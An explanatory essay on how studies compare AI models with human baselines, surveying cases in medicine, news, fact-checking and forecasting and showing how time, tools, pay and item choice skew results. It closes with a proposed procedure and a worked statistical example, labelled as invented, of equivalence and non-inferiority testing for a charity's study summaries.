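Metaculus's professionals and bots answered the same new questions in the same weeks, but in most of the eight cases the people and the AI were compared under less similar conditions. The table takes one comparison from each case. The last column gives a judgement about whether the choice of people and conditions probably made the AI look better or worse, regardless of which side won.

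| Case | People | Access conditions | Incentives | Items | Unit scored | Rater | AI probably looked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers (*Journal Watch*) | Medical experts writing for doctors | Full article, unknown time | Professional work | Clinical articles the digest had covered | Summary with any broad claim | Two coders, not blinded | Worse |
| News (EBU and BBC) | None | None | None | 30 questions based on real searches | Answer with any significant issue | Journalists who knew they were judging AI | No comparison |
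| Patient records (Van Veen) | Mostly hospital doctors | Knew the patient, often hurried | Routine work | Existing research collections | Pair of summaries | Ten doctors, blinded | Better |
| Hard diagnoses (Microsoft, 2025) | 21 generalists | No references or colleagues | Asked to finish many cases | Cases published because they were hard | One final diagnosis | Language model, checked by doctors | Much better |
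| Health questions (Ayers) | Doctors on Reddit | The question alone | Unpaid | Random forum questions | Pair of answers | Health professionals among the authors, blinded | Better |
| Fact-checking (SAFE) | Crowd workers | Unclear | Paid per task | Facts from models' answers | Single fact | Unnamed judges of 100 disagreements | Better |
| ForecastBench | Superforecasters | Nine days, discussion, market prices | $1,000 plus accuracy bonuses | Data and market questions | Median of about eight forecasts | Outcome or latest crowd forecast | Worse (pooled experts) and better (2024 panel) |
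| Metaculus (2026) | Ten professionals | Three days, discussion, probably AI | Pay unknown | New short-term questions | Team median | Outcome | Slightly better |

Some of the people in these comparisons were unusually careful, and others were tested under a severe handicap. Few people write as well as the *Journal Watch* experts or forecast as well as the superforecasters, while the physicians in Microsoft's study had to diagnose rare diseases without a textbook. The EBU and BBC tested no people, which left readers to compare the assistants with an imaginary journalist who makes no mistakes.

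Three of the seven human baselines (the digests, most of the hospital notes and the Reddit replies) existed before anyone thought of comparing them with a model. Such baselines take little effort to collect, and they show what people do when no researcher is watching. But nobody recorded how long the writers took or what else they knew, so it is hard to tell why they did better or worse than the model.

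### Measured effects and plausible ones

Only a few studies changed one part of the baseline and measured the effect. Kang and colleagues varied viewing time, and Microsoft's second study varied reference tools. *Humanity's First Exam* shows how much people's score rises when researchers drop the questions those same people found hard. On Metaculus, replacing the ten best bots with all 274 changed the result from a near tie to a heavy loss for the bots.

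Much of the other criticism is plausible but untested. Nobody seems to have paid the Reddit doctors for careful answers, had press officers summarize the papers that Peters and Chin-Yee used, or given SAFE's facts to newspaper fact-checkers. Critics can often predict which way a flaw in the baseline skews the comparison but not by how much, as with Microsoft's ban on reference tools.

### What time and tools change

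van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020), in *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, tested time and tools together. They gave 109 people 16 clinical questions, such as whether a patient who had a heart attack two days ago can start nicotine replacement therapy. Most participants were final-year medical students, and the rest were 16 physicians and 8 nurses. They answered from memory first, then again with a search engine for medical papers and a limit of three, six or nine minutes per question.

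Searching raised the share of correct answers from 34% to 54%, but it helped much less when people felt rushed.

| Time pressure people reported | Correct from memory | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| High | 31% | 41% |
| Medium | 35% | 55% |
| Low | 36% | 65% |

The table groups results by how rushed people said they felt, not by the time limits the researchers randomly assigned. Someone who can't find an answer may feel rushed even with nine minutes, so the table does not show the effect of the time limits themselves. The 20-point overall gain also doesn't come purely from the search engine, because people had spent an average of only 34 seconds on each question the first time.

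Other evidence on time pressure is mixed. The review *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* describes an experiment in which 42 physicians diagnosed less accurately when researchers made them feel they were falling behind. Two other studies in the review did not find this. In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, emergency physicians under time pressure worked significantly faster, but how often they listed the expected disease did not change significantly (p = 0.09). The study was small, so it could easily have missed a real loss of accuracy.

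Even specialists with reference tools can do much worse than a model. In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, 22 gastroenterologists suggested diagnoses for 67 cases with symptoms in their own field. They scored 45.5% with search engines or other traditional resources, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 76.1%. This weakens the suggestion that specialists would have erased Microsoft's lead, although these cases were also chosen for their difficulty.

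Tools also can't replace expertise. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions, people with doctorates in the relevant field get 65% right. Skilled people from other fields get only 34%, even with unrestricted web access, according to Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*

### What pay changes

Higher pay makes people try harder, but it doesn't necessarily make them much more accurate. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases*, tested 1,236 college students in Nairobi on problems that people usually get wrong. One asks for the probability that a woman has breast cancer after a positive mammogram, when 1% of women screened have it, the test detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of healthy women also test positive. The answer is

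(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078,

or about 8%, but most people guess far higher because they neglect how rare the disease is.

Some students could earn a bonus of $1.30 and others $130, which was more than a month's income. Students offered the larger bonus spent about 40% longer on the problems, but their error rates still ranged from 40% to 90%. Performance improved significantly on only one of the six tasks, which used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Enke and colleagues suggest that on the other tasks most people lacked the right method and could not find it by trying harder.

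Pay helps a little more when people judge the news. Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, asked 462 Americans whether 16 political headlines were accurate. A bonus of up to a dollar raised the average score from 10.43 to 11.01 out of 16 (65% to 69%). Most of the improvement came from people accepting true headlines that suited the other party, so some unpaid participants may have called headlines inaccurate that they knew were true.

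People have less knowledge to draw on when they judge unfamiliar claims. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, wrote 20 statements based on little-known social science findings and reversed half of them. Paying people 10 cents for each correct answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one reduced the partisan difference in their judgements by about a third. Stakes 15 times as high reduced it by only about a fifth, though those participants came from a different recruitment platform.

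Better pay alone would therefore probably not have made SAFE's crowd workers a much stronger baseline. But these experiments used short questions, and nobody in them had to write a summary. Pay may matter more for summaries, because a writer can catch mistakes by rereading the paper, which takes no new skill.

### What a promised reward does to a model

Promising money to a model seems to change its performance very little. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a grid. The models averaged 68.1% when told there was no bonus and 68.6% when promised 50 cents per correct answer.

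Meincke and colleagues tried larger promises, up to a trillion dollars, along with threats to punch the model or kick a puppy. None reliably improved the results of the five models they tested. Results on single questions rose by as much as 36 points or fell by as much as 35, so anyone who tests a prompt on a handful of questions can easily conclude that it works when it doesn't.

The evidence is less clear when a reward comes with feedback. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) asked three models to predict whether other models would answer mathematics questions correctly. Accuracy was 81.5% when the models bet a fictional currency on their predictions and 79.1% when they did not, but with nine runs in each condition the difference was not significant (p = 0.089). The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.4 to 5.2 points, so it includes both no effect and a useful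 one. The betting models also saw their winnings and losses after each round, so any gain might have come from that feedback.

Belotti and colleagues argue that a model has no effort to adjust. This is too strong for models that reason before they answer, since they can reason for longer or shorter. This study allowed them at most 2,048 tokens for reasoning and answer combined, which limited how much they could reason.

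Giving a model more room to reason can help it a great deal, so it is a better counterpart to giving people more time than promising the model a bonus. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) used a game with four buttons, one of which shows red 90% of the time while the others show red half the time. Players press buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then name the biased one. A perfect player would win 67.8% of games. People won about 61%, roughly the same as the best model.

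Extended reasoning cut the models' losses from misreading the evidence by 10.9 points on average, but it cut their losses from pressing uninformative buttons by only 3.0. Every model still chose evidence less effectively than people did. Comparing only final win rates would have hidden these differences, which matter because a model that gathers evidence badly may need a different fix from one that misreads it.

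### Existing standards

*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) offers three principles for comparing people with machine-learning systems. Researchers should allow for differences between human and machine abilities, match the test items, and run the human part as carefully as a psychology experiment, with a pilot, fair pay, attention checks, a measure of how much people vary, and participants from outside the research team. The requirement for outside participants would have excluded the seven doctors who wrote, summarized and rated the invented patient records in Shemtob's study.

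Their own experiment shows why the choice of items matters. The 134 participants learned to recognize invented objects, so nobody could draw on past experience. They could look at blurred reminders because the test was not about memory. The table compares the participants' accuracy with an image classifier's.

| Objects to recognize | People | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Seen five times, easy | 94.6% | 92.7% |
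| Seen five times, hard | 71.9% | 79.6% |
| Seen once, easy | 95.8% | 54.4% |
| Seen once, hard | 70.4% | 36.7% |

A test of the more familiar objects alone would have made the classifier look about as good as people.

Cowley and colleagues suggest removing items that may be too hard or frustrating for participants, since people who give up produce poor data. But removing these items also raises the human score. A researcher who wants to know whether a person or a model should do a job has to keep the hard items and find participants who can tolerate them.

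Reporting standards make a weak baseline easier to spot. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications and resources, and any differences between the human and AI tests. They ask developers without a human baseline to explain why and offer another point of reference. Such standards address a gap in reporting, because 28% of the picture benchmarks that Kang and colleagues audited gave a human score without stating how many people took part.

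In medicine, the TRIPOD-LLM checklist has 19 main items and 50 sub-items for studies of language models. *ELEVATE-GenAI* (2025) is a guideline for health economics. Its outline lists seven areas, including the model, the prompts, the evaluation settings and the people who evaluate the output. None is specifically about people who take the same test as the model. A medical study could therefore describe its model and raters in detail but include little about the doctors who took the same test.

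### A procedure for choosing the baseline

These standards mostly leave open which people to test. The following steps start from the decision that the comparison should inform.

1. State the decision and who will make it. "Are models better than doctors?" is too vague to settle the design, but "Should this clinic let a model draft replies to patients?" identifies the task, the people and the likely mistakes.
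2. Recruit the people who would otherwise do the work. If the alternative is a web search or no answer at all, test that too.
3. Add a smaller group of experts with generous time and tools, and report their score separately. This expert ceiling shows how much better the work could be, but it should not replace the ordinary baseline.
4. Draw items at random from real use, including easy questions, healthy patients and true claims. Extra hard cases are useful for finding weaknesses, provided their results stay separate.
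5. Fix the access conditions before the test. For people, this means time, pay, sources, colleagues and AI help. For models, it means the prompt, tools, number of attempts and room to reason.
6. Blind the raters, give all answers the same format, and ask the raters afterwards to guess who wrote each one. Have them count errors and judge how serious each is, as well as giving an overall score.
7. Publish each person's answer to every item, with names removed, along with the ratings. Holding back some items helps to keep the test usable for later models, which may otherwise learn the answers in training.

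The fifth step has become harder to enforce online. Belotti and colleagues calculated that, at 25 cents per correct answer, a participant could profit by giving their tasks to any of the 23 models. Someone who chose the best model for each task would get 93% right. Researchers who want unaided human answers may have to supervise participants, especially if they pay a bonus for accuracy.

Checks on the sixth step can be simple. McDuff and colleagues worried that their model had an advantage because it listed ten possible diagnoses while doctors usually listed fewer. When they cut its list for each case to the length of the doctor's, its accuracy stayed at about 59%, so longer lists did not explain its lead.

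### Equal conditions or realistic ones

People and models rarely work under the same conditions, so a test can't always be both equal and realistic. *Humanity's First Exam* barred people from using calculators, web search and word counters because the models had no tools either. This is fair for comparing what each can do unaided. But an office worker counting the words in a document will use a word counter, so the result is a poor guide to whether a person or a model should do that job.

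Equal rules can also handicap one side by accident. In Kang's study, many of the questions that people missed and models got right were about small details in large pictures. People could not zoom in, and some details may have been impossible to see on their screens. Kang and colleagues recommend letting people zoom in or labelling the human score as limited by the display.

Both kinds of test are worth running when a laboratory plans to publish a claim about ability that buyers will treat as advice, or when the reason for a gap would change what people do about it. For example, if doctors do worse than the model only when they have no references, their hospital can buy them a subscription, but if they still do worse with references, the hospital needs a different remedy.

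### A worked example

Suppose a medical charity publishes summaries of 400 new studies a year. Its press officers write them, and the charity is considering having a model write them instead. It randomly selects 200 recent papers from those it would normally cover, all published after the model's training data ended.

The model and three human groups each summarize every paper once. The groups are 20 press officers, 20 specialists as the expert ceiling, and 20 lay writers, whom the charity could hire for less. Each person summarizes ten papers, and all summaries are about 150 words.

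For a random half of the papers, the human writers have a 40-minute limit. Separately, for a random half, the charity promises them a bonus if the summary has no errors. It doesn't promise the model any reward. Each of the four combinations therefore covers 50 papers, and everyone who summarizes a given paper works under the same conditions. The charity supervises the writers because the bonus gives them a reason to consult a chatbot.

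Two blinded raters compare each summary with the full paper and call it faulty if it misstates at least one finding. The invented results are:

| Writer | Faulty summaries out of 200 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 30 | 15% |
| Model | 48 | 24% |
| Press officers | 56 | 28% |
| Lay writers | 70 | 35% |

The model's rate is 4 points lower than the press officers'. Some papers are harder than others for everyone, so the charity compares the summaries paper by paper to find out how much of this difference could be luck. Both summaries were faulty for 20 papers, only the model's for 28, only the press officer's for 36, and neither for 116.

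The first two groups of papers reveal nothing about which writer is better. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses the other 64. If the two writers were equally reliable, each would be expected to fail alone about 32 times. The test statistic is

(28 − 36)² / (28 + 36) = 1,

which gives a p-value of about 0.32, far from significant. The standard error of the difference is

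√(64 − 8²/200) / 200 ≈ 0.040,

or 4.0 points, so the 95% interval for the model's rate minus the press officers' runs from −11.8 to 3.8 points.

### Why a non-significant difference is not parity

The data are compatible with the model making far fewer faulty summaries than the press officers or slightly more, so they don't show that the two are equally accurate. A smaller study would have had an even wider interval and a better chance of finding "no significant difference", so treating that result as proof of equal accuracy would reward researchers for collecting too little data.

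An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is too large to ignore, and requires evidence against it. The charity first sets a margin, the largest difference it would consider unimportant. It chooses 5 points, which on 400 summaries a year would mean 20 more faulty ones. It then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the model is at least 5 points worse and the other to rule out that it is at least 5 points better. At the usual 5% level, both possibilities are ruled out only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and 5.

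Here the 90% interval is

−4 ± 1.645 × 4.0, or −10.6 to 2.6.

The study therefore does not show equivalence, because the model may be much better than the press officers. But the upper end is below 5, so on this calculation the model is at most 5 points worse. This is called non-inferiority, and it may be enough for the charity to switch.

Evaluators have to set the margin before they see the interval, because afterward they can choose a margin that fits it. With a margin of 11 points, the same data would have shown equivalence, but that margin would allow 44 extra faulty summaries a year.

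#### Variation between people

The calculation so far treats the 200 human summaries as independent, but only 20 press officers wrote them. If one habitually exaggerates, that affects ten papers at once. When each person contributes m results and the correlation between one person's results is r, the variance grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)r.

With ten papers each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. The standard error rises from 4.0 to 6.7 points and the 90% interval becomes −15.0 to 7.0, so the charity can no longer rule out that the model is more than 5 points worse than press officers in general. With 100 press officers summarizing two papers each, the factor would be only 1.2 and the interval −11.2 to 3.2. The number of people can therefore matter as much as the number of texts.

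Ranking the individual press officers would be a mistake, though. Even if all 20 had the same 28% chance of writing a faulty summary, luck alone would probably give the best officer zero or one faulty summary out of ten and the worst five or six.

A fuller analysis would put all 800 summaries into one statistical model, such as

log(p / (1 − p)) = group + time limit + bonus + writer + paper,

where p is the chance that a summary is faulty. The writer and paper terms allow for careless people and difficult texts. Extra terms would show whether the time limit or the bonus affected some groups more than others. The charity should also run the AI model several times on some of the papers, because its answers can vary too.

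#### Variation between conditions

The overall rate for the press officers hides a large difference between conditions:

| | Model | Press officers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 papers with the time limit | 24% | 36% |
| 100 papers without it | 24% | 20% |

The model did better than hurried press officers and slightly worse than unhurried ones. The bonus mattered less than the time limit: 25% of the press officers' summaries were faulty when they could earn it and 31% when they couldn't. The 28% average applies to an office where people have a time limit on half the papers and a bonus on half, which probably isn't how any real press office works.

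The charity should therefore decide beforehand which conditions match its own office and base the main test on those. If its press officers normally have 40 minutes, the first row applies and, judging by the second, more time might improve the summaries as much as a model would. With only 100 papers in each row, both comparisons are less certain than the overall one.

Proving parity would require a much larger study. If the true difference were zero and the two sides disagreed as often as they did here, the charity would need about 1,100 papers for an 80% chance of passing the 5-point equivalence test, even before allowing for variation between writers. Few researchers can pay for that many human summaries, but they can report which differences their data rule out. For example, Enke and colleagues reported that most effects of the very large bonuses in Nairobi were not significant, and they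 also calculated that the bonuses could not have improved performance by more than 3 to 18 points, depending on the task.
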